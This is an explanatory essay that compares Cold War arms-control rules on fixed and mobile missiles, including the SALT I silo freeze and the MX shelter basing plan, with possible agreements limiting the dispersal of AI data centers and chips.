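# Cold War Limits on Mobile and Dispersed Missiles as Models for Limiting the Dispersal of AI Compute

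## Why the location of missiles was regulated, and why the location of AI chips might be

Between 1972 and 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed agreements limiting their long-range nuclear missiles. Several of the rules restricted where each side could build fixed launchers, where it could park mobile missiles, and how far those missiles could travel. Some writers on AI policy now draw on Cold War arms control for ideas about the data centers where companies develop the most capable AI systems.

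### Silos, warheads and the first strike

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based rocket that carries explosive warheads above the atmosphere to another continent. The SALT II treaty of 1979 set the minimum range at 5,500 km. Crews fire the missile from a launcher, which may be a truck, a railcar or a silo (a covered concrete shaft in the ground). Negotiators mostly counted launchers because satellites could detect silos but not the number of missiles stored inside factories.

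A silo protects a missile against near misses, so its value depends on the attacker's accuracy. Planners measure accuracy by the circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of the circle around a target within which half the warheads land. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within some lethal radius R, and misses scatter around the target in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that one warhead succeeds is 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²). When R equals the CEP, that chance is 50%. Halving the CEP raises it to about 94%. Improving guidance was much easier than getting the same gain from a bigger bomb, which would have to be about eight times as powerful because the lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of explosive power.

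The other change was to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, using multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs). A hypothetical example shows why this mattered. Suppose each side has 1,000 silos and 1,000 single-warhead missiles, and an attacker wants to aim two warheads at every enemy silo. The attacker would need 2,000 missiles, twice as many as it has, and would use up its whole arsenal trying. If each missile carried ten warheads, 200 missiles would be enough to cover every enemy silo, leaving 800 in reserve.

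That arithmetic made a first strike thinkable, meaning an attack to destroy the opponent's nuclear forces before they can be launched. It also made crises more dangerous for both sides. A government that expects to lose its missiles in the first half hour has a reason to fire them early, and its rival, knowing this, has a reason to fire even earlier.

American officials took the threat to silos seriously well before the missiles that posed it were ready. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980), the search for a safer way to base ICBMs began in the mid-1960s, when trends in technology suggested that fixed targets would eventually become vulnerable. By 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown expected that "within a year or two" the Soviet SS-18, a large missile with ten warheads, would put most American silos at risk from a relatively small part of the Soviet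 force. His annual report, quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Insuring Survivability* (1980), added that for planning purposes the United States had to assume a surprise attack could destroy its ICBMs within a very short time.

Brown was describing a prudent assumption, and physicists who did the calculations were less sure of the timing. *ICBM vulnerability*, a review in the *American Journal of Physics*, judged that American ICBMs might still survive an attack at the time of writing but would certainly be vulnerable by the mid-1990s. Any such forecast is very uncertain, since nobody has ever fired hundreds of missiles at hundreds of silos. Losing the silos would not have disarmed the United States, which also had bombers and missile submarines. Still, both superpowers had to plan for the possible loss of their silo missiles, which were vulnerable because they stayed in known places.

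### Hiding a missile and counting it

The obvious remedy is to make the missile mobile. Survivability, the chance that a weapon outlasts the enemy's first attack, rises steeply once the attacker no longer knows where to aim. With 30 minutes' warning, a truck carrying an ICBM at 40 km an hour could be anywhere within 20 km of its starting point, an area of about 1,250 square km if the ground allows it to drive in every direction. If one warhead destroys trucks within 3 km, the attacker must use about 45 warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying a single missile, whereas he might use two against a silo. The exchange, which used to favor the attacker, now works heavily against him, so the truck's owner can wait to see whether the alarm was false.

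Mobile missiles make a treaty limit hard to verify. A state that signs a limit wants to check that its rival is complying, because it cannot rely on the rival's word. Silos are easy to count because they stay in place, but two sightings of a missile truck in different forests on different days may be two trucks or the same one. If a treaty allows 300 missiles and a state estimates that its rival has between 250 and 400, it cannot tell whether the rival is complying. It may then build more missiles as insurance, which would continue the arms race that the treaty was meant to stop.

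Mobile missiles can therefore make a crisis less dangerous while making it harder to verify how many missiles each side has. These effects conflict less than they seem to, because verification and attack require different information. An observer checking a limit needs to know the total number of missiles, while an attacker needs to know where each missile will be when his warheads arrive. A scheme that revealed the total but kept the positions secret, or revealed them only once they were out of date, could in principle allow verification without helping an attacker, and much of the ingenuity of Cold War arms control went into finding one. The jargon of the period reflects this effort. In a glossary on the MX missile, the Congressional Research Service (1981) listed "preservation of location uncertainty" with its own abbreviation, PLU.

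Negotiators seem to have felt the difficulty. START I, the strategic arms treaty that the superpowers signed in 1991, allowed each side 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles, of which only 1,100 could be on mobile ICBMs, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I)* (2022). Both sides agreed to exchange data on where their missiles and bombers were and to admit inspectors, and American monitors could watch the production of Russian mobile missiles. This evidence is indirect, since negotiators could have had other motives for the low ceiling on mobile missiles.

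### Checking from orbit

The earlier agreements were verified with much less access. Before the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks ended in 1972, researchers had worked hard on ways to verify an agreement without entering the other side's territory, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The agreements therefore relied on "national technical means", the treaty phrase for a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors. Photographic satellites took the place of inspectors, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I (Interim Agreement)* (2022). This method suits silos well because digging one takes months and leaves a large hole, so a satellite that passes over repeatedly will photograph the work at some stage.

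Monitoring by technical means works only if the other side does not block the view. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I* reproduces the article in which the two governments promised not to interfere with each other's technical means or use deliberate concealment that would impede them. However, neither had to change its current construction or assembly practices. A builder could keep putting up the sheds it had always used but could not add one to hide work from a camera, and telling the two apart is a matter of judgment.

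### AI chips and the places that hold them

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Training is the long computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers inside it. Running the trained model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Both require large numbers of chips, which companies house in data centers. The research organization Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more buildings near each other that share a hardware owner or an operator and run specialized AI hardware. Its rule of thumb for "near" is less than 10 km. A treaty limiting the number of sites would need a more exact definition, because a state trying to stay under the limit would have every reason to dispute where one site ends and the next begins.

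Frontier compute means the large concentrations of AI chips that developers need for the most capable models. Sites are usually measured by IT power, the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone. As of November 2026, the largest site Epoch AI tracks is the one at New Carlisle that Amazon and the AI company Anthropic share, at about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, though comparing the city's consumption with the site's capacity slightly overstates the site's relative size. Epoch AI says about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle's capacity could plausibly be anywhere from about 740 to 1,450 megawatts. Its lead over the second-largest site, Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts, is well within that error.

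Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record site held the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024 and about 300,000 in June 2025. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

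Like a missile silo, a gigawatt data center is fixed, takes a long time to build, and can be found by anyone with satellite pictures. Epoch AI finds and sizes sites largely from commercial and public imagery, permits and company statements. Where it does not know which chips a site uses, it estimates the power from the visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI acknowledges that data centers below 100 megawatts are harder to find and that together they may use a significant amount of power. Standalone chips such as the H100 are also portable enough to smuggle, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), although some specialized hardware is much harder to steal. And unlike a silo, which has one purpose, a data center may train a new model in one hall and serve shoppers in another, so a picture of the building reveals little about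 what it is for.

### Data centers as targets

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East. The strikes caused structural damage and cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further harm. Iran's state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had picked the facility in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence work. Brookings concludes that data centers are costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable, since the loss of cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (Axios, 2026) cites experts who say that strikes or cyberattacks could also reach sites inside the United States and that the Pentagon has little spare capacity to replace what it lost.

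An owner who fears such attacks can try to protect the site. Brookings lists reinforced buildings, underground construction, jamming and air defense, but doubts that they would hold against sustained swarms of cheap drones. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are even more pessimistic about burying a large AI project. They write that construction would take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data center, that the total cost would be several hundred billion dollars, and that the bunker would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

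Dispersal is the other way to protect AI compute from attack, and the one with a precedent in missiles. It can mean building more sites, moving chips between them, or splitting one training job across several. An attacker then has more targets to find and hit, and no single strike ends the project. Dispersal doesn't require secrecy, though small sites are easier to hide.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a contested proposal in which states deter a bid for AI dominance by staying able to sabotage each other's projects. They want formal understandings that neither side will fortify its data centers, modeled on the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers gave up most defenses against ballistic missiles. Those understandings concern fortification, but a promise not to disperse chips would extend the same reasoning, because a project spread over fifty sites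 may be as hard to disable as one under a mountain. This raises the question of whether AI powers could agree to limit the scattering and moving of their chips, and whether each could check that the other was complying.

Cold War strategists generally wanted each side's missiles to survive, since a government confident that it could retaliate has no need to launch quickly. They worried about mobile launchers because they were hard to count. MAIM, by contrast, depends on AI projects being vulnerable, so dispersal harms a rival by making the chips harder to disable as well as harder to count. The chips' owner also has to consider other kinds of attack. The drone attacks of March 2026 were part of a regional war, and nobody has suggested that Iran was trying to halt a race to superintelligence. A promise to keep compute concentrated would leave the owner just as exposed to attacks of that kind,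 and to attacks by states that had not signed the agreement.

### Agreements in force by late 2026

News reports up to late November 2026 describe no agreement in force that limits where a state may locate compute. Washington and Beijing are holding a dialogue on AI, which Berkowitz (2026) reported in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. After the two presidents met in November, American officials announced an agreement on a different subject, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

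The existing rules on where chips can be located are export controls. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department announced an interim rule aimed at Chinese and other companies that rent American chips in foreign data centers. Accounts of its reach differ. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes new restrictions on sales to data centers in the more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes. UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes a license requirement for data centers in any country that could supply computing to companies from the embargoed ones. The second account fits better with CyberScoop's quotation from the rule, which refers to companies "headquartered in countries of concern" wherever their chips may be. According to UA.News, the rule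 applies above a capacity of roughly 750 H100 or H200 chips, about one four-hundredth of the capacity of the record site of June 2025. Exporters also need new licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on.

Such a rule affects where compute ends up, and enforcing it requires some knowledge of where chips are. But the United States imposed it alone, to hold a rival back, and accepted no limit on its own data centers in return.

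## The SALT I freeze on new missile silos

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement in Moscow on May 26, 1972. This part of SALT I covered offensive weapons and was the first limit the superpowers accepted on their own long-range missiles. Both governments promised not to start building new missile silos. A commentary reprinted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021) calls the agreement "a holding action", meant to slow the competition while negotiators worked on a fuller treaty.

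### What each side promised

The agreement has eight short articles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972) reproduces them along with the statements the two delegations exchanged, which proved almost as important as the articles.

In Article I, the two governments agreed not to start building "additional fixed land-based" ICBM launchers after July 1, 1972. They could finish any silo already under active construction when they signed. The article set no numerical ceiling, so each country was limited to the launchers it already had or was building. American officials put these at 1,054 for the United States, all in service, and an estimated 1,618 for the Soviet Union. About 90 of the Soviet silos were unfinished, according to a Defense Department paper that Connor (1976) circulated inside the White House in *SALT Compliance*.

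Article II barred both sides from converting launchers for light ICBMs, or for older types dating from before 1964, into launchers for newer heavy ICBMs. American negotiators wanted to keep the Soviets from putting the very large SS-9 missile into silos built for the smaller SS-11. The delegations added an agreed statement that modernization would not "significantly" increase the dimensions of silos. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, then said this meant an increase of no more than 10–15 percent, and his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, confirmed this interpretation.

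Article III and a protocol covered submarines, and here the two sides did write down numbers:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, in service or under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 (American estimate) |
| Submarine missile launchers allowed without trade-ins | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine missile launchers allowed with trade-ins | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

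To go from the second row to the third, a country had to retire an equal number of pre-1964 ICBM launchers or launchers on older submarines. This let both sides legally move part of their force from known sites on land to unknown locations at sea while keeping the total constant.

Article IV allowed each side to modernize and replace its missiles and launchers. Article V contained the promises, described earlier, to verify by national technical means and not to hide things from them. Article VI sent disputes to the Standing Consultative Commission, made up of American and Soviet officials who met privately in Geneva. The last two articles committed the parties to further talks, set a term of five years, and allowed either to withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests.

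The agreement's five-year term ended in October 1977 without a replacement, but the two sides were still exchanging notifications under its procedures in August 1979. By then they had signed SALT II, which repeated the ban on starting construction of additional fixed ICBM launchers (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*).

### How satellites could check the rule

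In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers themselves, rather than on launchers. The Soviets rejected it, saying it would require extensive inspections on their territory. Sidney Graybeal, a former CIA missile analyst who later represented the United States on the Standing Consultative Commission, thought the Soviets' inferior position in 1964 was probably another main reason. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, in its *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), that American planners switched to launchers around 1966 because satellites and other sensors could monitor them more easily.

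A ban on starting new silos is especially easy to monitor because digging is slow and silos don't move. An analyst with a list of existing sites only has to look for digging elsewhere. If clouds and the satellite's schedule leave a 50% chance of a clear picture of a given spot each month, a silo that takes a year to build has about a 1 in 4,000 chance (0.5 to the twelfth power) of never being clearly photographed during construction.

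The trade-in rule also required the Americans to watch silos being dismantled. Under procedures that the commission finished in 1974, the Soviets had to dismantle each replaced launcher within four months after the new submarine began its sea trials, and leave it in such a state that restoring it would take about as long as building a new one. The CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* shows how closely analysts could follow this work. They judged that at least 39 of the 67 launchers due for complete dismantling by early October 1976 had been completely dismantled. Work on another 20 was essentially done, but some equipment remained at the sites.

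The Soviets had missed dismantling deadlines earlier that year. They admitted it before the Americans raised it, and agreed to send no more replacement submarines on sea trials until they caught up. Graybeal considered this breach of the dismantling procedures the only clear Soviet violation he knew of. Raymond McCrory of the CIA told the senators he had no evidence that the Soviets had ever had more operational launchers than the agreement allowed.

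A later figure supports him. In June 1979 the Soviet Union declared 1,398 ICBM launchers and 950 submarine launchers, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1979). Filling the submarine allowance meant retiring 210 older launchers. If nearly all of those were ICBM launchers, the American estimate of 1,618 would have fallen to about 1,408, within ten of the Soviet figure.

Concealment caused more trouble because of the clause exempting current construction practices. American crews had put shelters over their Minuteman silos since 1962 to protect the work from the weather. The early shelters covered 300 or 700 square feet. In 1973 the crews began using prefabricated ones of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Soviets called this deliberate concealment, and the Americans replied that the shelters protected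 fresh concrete and welds. Both claims could be true, since a roof that keeps out rain also blocks a camera. Graybeal thought this was the Soviets' only legitimate complaint. The United States cut the shelters' size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979, and SALT II banned any silo shelter that impeded verification.

The exemption protected the Soviets too. When the Americans complained in 1975 about covers over submarine hulls, the Soviets answered that their shipyards had always worked this way and that American shipyards did the same. Two years later American satellites found a large net over a test silo the Soviets were converting. The Soviets denied that the agreement applied to it but took the net down. In these cases the commission seems to have been useful mainly because each side could complain in private and the other could change what it was doing without admitting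 a breach.

### Larger missiles in permitted silos

The freeze fixed the number and location of silos and roughly fixed their size. It restricted the missiles inside them much less, since Article IV allowed each side to replace them. A freeze on building data centers might similarly leave owners free to install better chips.

The American delegation had foreseen part of this problem. It proposed defining a heavy missile as one larger than about 70 cubic meters, roughly the size of the SS-11, but the Soviets refused. During the talks, a Soviet adviser also told an American adviser about a coming missile between the SS-11 and the SS-9 in size. On the last day, Smith declared that the United States would consider an ICBM heavy if its volume was significantly larger than that of the largest light ICBM then in service. The statement was unilateral, and the Soviet delegation made its disagreement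 clear.

The Soviets began testing the SS-19 in April 1973. It was about 50 percent larger in volume than the SS-11, though American analysts needed some time to establish this. Increasing both the width and the depth of a silo by 15 percent raises its volume by about 52 percent (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15), so a missile could grow this much within the silo rule. Smith's wording did not settle whether the allowance applied to one dimension or to both. A designer could also fit a larger missile by leaving less empty space around it.

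When the United States objected to the SS-19 in the commission in early 1975, the Soviets replied that the agreement limited launchers and not missiles, which was a correct reading of the text. Graybeal told the senators that the silo rule had kept the SS-9 out of SS-11 silos, as intended, and that "no one should have dreamed" that it would stop the SS-19. Congress had nevertheless heard explanations suggesting that Smith's statement controlled the size of light missiles. In SALT II the two governments finally defined the line between light and heavy missiles by launch weight and throw-weight, the payload a missile can deliver. They set the line at the SS-19, which became the largest light missile allowed.

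The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argues that the Soviets deliberately left such gaps, keeping terms undefined to protect weapons they were developing, and that American officials defeated their own purposes by defending the outcome on legal grounds. Graybeal agreed that the Soviets cared only about the letter of an agreement, and concluded that negotiators should get what matters into the agreed text. He also warned that a very precise limit can invite the other side to design around it. The disagreement is about whether the Americans could have gotten a better text in 1972. They tried to get a definition and failed, so the alternative may have been no agreement on silo size at all.

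The larger omission was warheads, which the Interim Agreement did not limit. Both sides could therefore put MIRVs on the missiles they already had, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* points out. By June 1979 the Soviets had declared 608 ICBM launchers equipped for missiles with MIRVs. Even at four warheads each, those launchers would carry 2,432 warheads, enough to aim two at each of the 1,054 American silos with more than 300 left over. Article I prohibited the United States from digging more silos to give the attacker more targets. Freezing launchers but not warheads therefore made whichever side depended on silos more vulnerable to a first strike.

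The United States might not have been safer without the agreement. In May 1972 the Soviet Union had about 90 silos under construction and the United States had none. Without a freeze, the Soviets could have had more silos as well as more warheads in each. But the American delegation had said that the next round of talks should reduce threats to the survivability of both sides' retaliatory forces, and by that standard the freeze accomplished little.

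A limit on launchers also leaves spare missiles uncounted, since a silo that can fire a second missile still counts as one launcher. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments*, Robin Beard, a Republican congressman from Tennessee, described a Soviet exercise in which crews had reloaded between 25 and 40 SS-18 silos. His account is weak evidence about the exercise because it was secondhand and he was using it to attack SALT II.

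### Mobile launchers

Article I covered only "fixed" launchers, so a country could build any number of truck-mounted or rail-mounted ICBM launchers. The United States had wanted an explicit ban on deploying them. On May 20, 1972, six days before the signing, its delegation withdrew the proposal to conclude the agreement. It said that the two sides would take up mobile launchers in later talks, and that in the meantime the United States would consider their deployment "inconsistent with the objectives" of the agreement.

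The American statement did not legally bind the Soviets, and it is hard to judge whether it influenced them anyway. They tested a suitable missile, the SS-16. Graybeal said that they could have deployed it, and that the statement may or may not have been part of the reason they held back. It might have worked as a warning that deployment would put the rest of the agreement at risk. The Soviets might equally have had technical problems or no great need of the missile.

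It is not certain that the Soviets held back from deploying the mobile SS-16. At the 1979 hearing, Senator John Glenn cited an *Aviation Week* report that 40 were already in the field. Officials deleted the CIA's reply from the transcript before publication. The Soviet declaration of that June had listed all 1,398 ICBM launchers as fixed. A similar dispute could not have arisen over 40 ordinary silos, because either government could have produced a photograph of each one.

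Glenn concluded from the SS-19 and other cases that unilateral statements gave senators a false sense of security. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner at the time, agreed that the statements did not bind the Soviets but thought they were useful for conveying what the United States intended. Such statements could also backfire. The United States had once said unilaterally that it would not object to certain air-defense radars being used for safety at missile test ranges. When it later complained that a Soviet radar of this kind was tracking ballistic missiles, the Soviets replied that the radar was being used for range safety. The two sides left mobile launchers to SALT II and, later, START I.

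### The launch-control silos

In early 1973, less than a year after the freeze began, the Soviets started digging new silos. If these had been for ICBMs, they would have violated Article I. Nixon raised them with Brezhnev when he visited Washington that June, and the governments exchanged several notes. The Soviets said that the silos were hardened launch-control facilities, underground posts from which crews would command missiles in other silos nearby.

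American analysts had already guessed this but could not confirm it, because the satellites easily found the holes but could not show what they were for. Construction continued through 1974, next to older launch-control sites, and further intelligence gradually persuaded the analysts that the Soviets were probably telling the truth. They reached the same conclusion about some of the silos already under construction when Nixon and Brezhnev signed. The American figure of 1,618 included all of those, so it was probably a little too high.

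The new control silos might still be converted into launchers later. If the Soviets built them across their whole ICBM force, they would have about 150, according to the paper in Connor. Converting all 150 would have added about 9 percent to the Soviet total, and much of the slow, visible work would already have been done. The United States therefore raised the matter at a special session of the commission in January and February 1975, where the Soviets repeated that the silos could not launch missiles. A year later American analysts had still found no feature that would definitely prevent conversion, and the Soviets had not agreed to a visible design change that would rule it out.

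The dispute also did political damage in Washington. In a 1975 conversation with Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, a record of which is in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger complained that Senator Henry Jackson was using the loopholes and ambiguities of SALT I to attack the Vladivostok accord, the outline for its successor. Kissinger listed four issues they needed to discuss: the control silos, the SS-19, concealment and the radar.

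In early 1977 the United States closed the discussion because it had concluded that the Soviets were using the silos for launch control, but said it would keep watching for signs of any other use. The question of conversion stayed open until START I. When the two delegations concluded that treaty in July 1991, their heads also signed a legally binding letter with detailed provisions for verifying that neither side converted launch-control silos into missile launchers, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

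## The MX plan to hide missiles among shelters

American analysts struggled with the Soviet launch-control silos because satellites could locate a silo but not show what was in it. In 1979 the Carter administration proposed using this limitation to hide the MX, a new ICBM that carried ten warheads. The United States would build thousands of identical shelters and secretly move a much smaller number of missiles among them, while still letting the Soviet Union check how many missiles there were. The scheme became known as multiple protective shelters.

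### Two hundred missiles and 4,600 shelters

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions, described the layout in *MX Missile Basing* (1981). The Air Force would put one missile in each of 200 clusters in the valleys of Nevada and Utah. Each cluster would also have 23 concrete shelters about a mile apart, 22 decoys, a maintenance building and one very large truck. The truck would back up to a shelter and slide the missile or a decoy inside.

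An attacker who did not know which shelters held the 200 missiles would have to aim at all 4,600, or 23 per missile, but one who knew could destroy the force with as few as 200 warheads.

The shelters could be much weaker than silos because they only had to survive a hit on the next shelter, a mile away, rather than a direct hit. OTA assumed that 85% of attacking warheads would destroy the shelters they were aimed at. If the Soviets sent one warhead to every shelter, they would use 4,600 warheads to destroy about 170 missiles carrying 1,700 warheads, or 2.7 warheads for each one destroyed. Against an ordinary silo, they could use two warheads to destroy a missile carrying ten. The shelters would therefore make the Soviets use about 13 times as many warheads for each one they destroyed, as long as the missiles' locations stayed secret.

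### Why the plan needed a limit on Soviet warheads

The number of surviving missiles would depend on how many warheads the Soviets could aim at the 4,600 shelters. If they aimed W warheads, up to one per shelter, about 4,600 − 0.85W shelters would survive. One shelter in 23 held a missile, so about (4,600 − 0.85W)/23 missiles would survive. An attack with 2,700 warheads would leave about 2,300 shelters and 100 missiles.

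OTA estimated that the Soviets might have up to 7,000 warheads available for this attack by 1990. They could then hit every shelter once, leaving about 690 standing, and have 2,400 warheads left over. Without knowing which shelters were still standing, they would aim most of the extra warheads at shelters already destroyed, so each would have only about a 13% chance (0.85 × 0.15) of destroying a surviving one. About 384 shelters and 17 missiles would remain.

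For 100 missiles to survive an attack by 7,000 warheads, the United States would need 8,250 shelters (0.85 × 7,000 + 2,300) and about 360 missiles. Against the 12,000 warheads that OTA thought possible by 1995, it would need 12,500 shelters. OTA reached the 12,000 figure by assuming that the Soviet buildup of the 1970s would continue, an assumption it called conservative. The Soviets might instead have spent the money on protecting their own missiles, since the accurate MX would threaten Soviet silos.

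Soule and Davison (1979), in *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing*, estimated for the Congressional Budget Office what it would cost for 1,000 American warheads to survive a Soviet attack, and how that cost would grow. Carter had not yet settled on a design, so they used a slightly different one, with 5,500 vertical shelters and 310 missiles in the basic case. Their costs include 12.5 years of operation.

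| What the Soviets do | Warheads on their multiple-warhead ICBMs | American cost (billions of 1980 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept deeper cuts than SALT II required | 3,900 | 27 |
| Keep 820 missiles with their current warheads | 5,928 | 35 |
| Put the most warheads SALT II allowed on 820 missiles | 8,200 | 41 |
| Build 1,400 missiles with current warheads | 9,100 | 45 |
| Keep 820 missiles but give each many smaller warheads | 15,000 | 48 |
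| Build 1,400 missiles with many smaller warheads | 23,000 | 63 |

If the Soviets had switched to smaller warheads, the American cost would have risen more slowly than the number of warheads, presumably because shelters can be closer together when each explosion is weaker. Still, an unlimited Soviet buildup would have nearly doubled the American cost.

The MX shelter plan depended on SALT II, which would have capped multiple-warhead ICBM launchers at 820 and stopped either side from testing missiles with more warheads than the treaty allowed. *The MX Weapon System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), warned that the Air Force had sized the system on the assumption that these limits would hold, and that without them nobody could predict how many shelters the country would need or what they would cost. The United States had not ratified SALT II. Even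 if it had, the treaty would have expired at the end of 1985, before the first MX missiles were due in July 1986.

SALT II also did not limit how many missiles either country could store. Soule and Davison calculated that the United States could offset 4,500 extra Soviet warheads on hidden missiles by doubling the number of shelters to 11,000. The added shelters would have cost as much as $14 billion, or about $2.5 million each, whether or not the hidden missiles existed.

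The United States couldn't save money by building half the system. In the basic case, Soule and Davison found that the first 2,500 shelters would preserve only about 150 warheads, because the Soviets could still hit every shelter. Extra shelters became valuable only once there were more than the Soviets could destroy.

The Air Force also could not easily wait to see what the Soviets did. OTA calculated that at the planned rate of about 100 shelters a month, the total would not approach 8,250 until 1992. Building faster would have required a decision by 1983 or 1984, probably before American intelligence could tell how many warheads the Soviets would have in 1990.

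The Pentagon was more optimistic. GAO reported that defense officials argued a shelter would cost the United States no more than a warhead would cost the Soviet Union, so the Soviets might see that they couldn't win such a race. OTA thought a rapid American buildup might persuade them not to try, but the United States would probably learn this only after it had paid for the extra shelters. A cheaper option was to add a defense against incoming warheads. OTA thought this could in effect double the number of shelters, since the Soviets would have to aim two warheads at each one. But it would have required changing or leaving the 1972 treaty that limited missile defenses.

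### Keeping the location secret

The plan also depended on keeping the Soviets from telling a shelter with a missile from one with a decoy. OTA considered this so difficult that it compared the task to developing a new technology.

To put a missile in place, the truck would visit every shelter in the cluster. The crew would leave the missile at one shelter and leave decoys or go through the same motions at the others. They had to take the same time and use the same equipment at each stop. In the design that Soule and Davison studied, repair crews would also visit shelters without missiles and pretend to fix things. OTA worried that a driver who knew where the missile was might reveal its location through his behavior or in conversation with colleagues.

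The decoy had to match the missile in many physical ways. OTA listed ten kinds of signature, meaning measurable signs that a missile was present. They included:

- **Weight.** A heavy truck tilts the ground slightly and sends out seismic waves that can travel for miles, so the decoy had to weigh as much as the missile and its launcher.
- **Heat and power.** The missile's equipment would draw 10 to 20 kilowatts, so the other shelters needed dummy electrical loads.
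- **Magnetism.** The missile's launcher contained a lot of metal, so the decoy needed suitable metal in the right places.
- **Radiation.** The plutonium in the warheads gave off gamma rays and neutrons, which engineers could shield or, as Soule and Davison suggested, imitate by putting nuclear material on the trucks.
- **Chemicals and sound.** Rocket fuel releases traces of vapor and cooling fans make noise, and a decoy could be made to do both.

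Some of these signs were detectable only at close range. The magnetic signal falls with the cube of the distance, so at 100 feet it would be more than a million times as strong as at two miles. The short range might have offered more protection if the Air Force had closed the whole area to the public, but it planned to fence only the land right around each shelter, about 33 square miles in total according to GAO, and leave the surrounding land open to ranchers, miners and anyone else.

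A spy could hide a sensor near a road. If it could detect the missile inside a passing truck, one sensor in the middle of a cluster would show which half the missile was in. Sensors in every cluster would have cut the number of shelters the Soviets had to hit from 4,600 to about 2,300. GAO reported that the Air Force was considering wider strips of land where its guards could search for sensors, as well as new laws against them.

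Soule and Davison expected that if the decoys worked, crews would move each missile only a few times a year, when it needed repairs, because frequent moves would add to the cost. But the Air Force wanted to be able to reshuffle all 200 missiles within about nine hours if it suspected the Soviets had found them or if a crisis was developing.

OTA noted that the United States might not notice a break in secrecy, and that one overlooked signature might be enough to cause one. It found no physical law that made hiding the missiles impossible, but thought nobody could be confident of success before full-scale tests, which the Air Force had scheduled to run into 1983. Even successful tests could leave doubts. On the other hand, a leak about a few missiles would not have endangered the rest, and a Soviet government would have had to be very sure of its spies before starting a nuclear war on their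 information.

### Letting satellites count the missiles

GAO described how the designers planned to let the Soviets confirm the total of 200 missiles without learning their locations:

1. Workers would put the missiles and launchers together in a separate assembly area, with as much of the work as possible visible to satellites. Soviet analysts could count each missile as it was finished.
2. Special vehicles would carry the missiles to the clusters along a dedicated network of about 1,400 miles of strengthened roads. Other roads could not take vehicles of that size and weight, so a missile could not easily arrive by another route.
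3. An earth barrier would close each cluster off from this network. Crews would have to remove the barrier to bring in another missile, and satellites would see that they had done so.
4. Each shelter would have two removable ports in its roof, under five feet of earth. At least once a year crews would dig them out and open them so that satellites could look inside.

If the Soviets counted 200 missiles leaving the assembly area, there should be no more than 200 in the clusters. Opening the roofs of one cluster would test this, since only one of its 23 shelters should contain a missile. This would presumably also reveal which shelter held the missile, so crews would then have to reshuffle the cluster. The Soviets would still have an accurate count but would no longer know the missile's location.

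The decoys could have made the missile count unreliable if they had come in by the same route as the missiles. In the earlier version that Soule and Davison describe, workers would therefore assemble the decoys inside the deployment area. The Air Force would also keep large buildings away from the shelters, so that nobody could secretly assemble missiles nearby.

GAO doubted that all of this was needed. It thought open assembly and controlled entry alone should prevent the United States from secretly adding missiles. The barriers and ports would cost about $1 billion, and GAO concluded that the ports "appear unnecessary." It recommended that the Secretary of Defense study the question again. Congress had already questioned the ports and asked the Air Force what they would cost.

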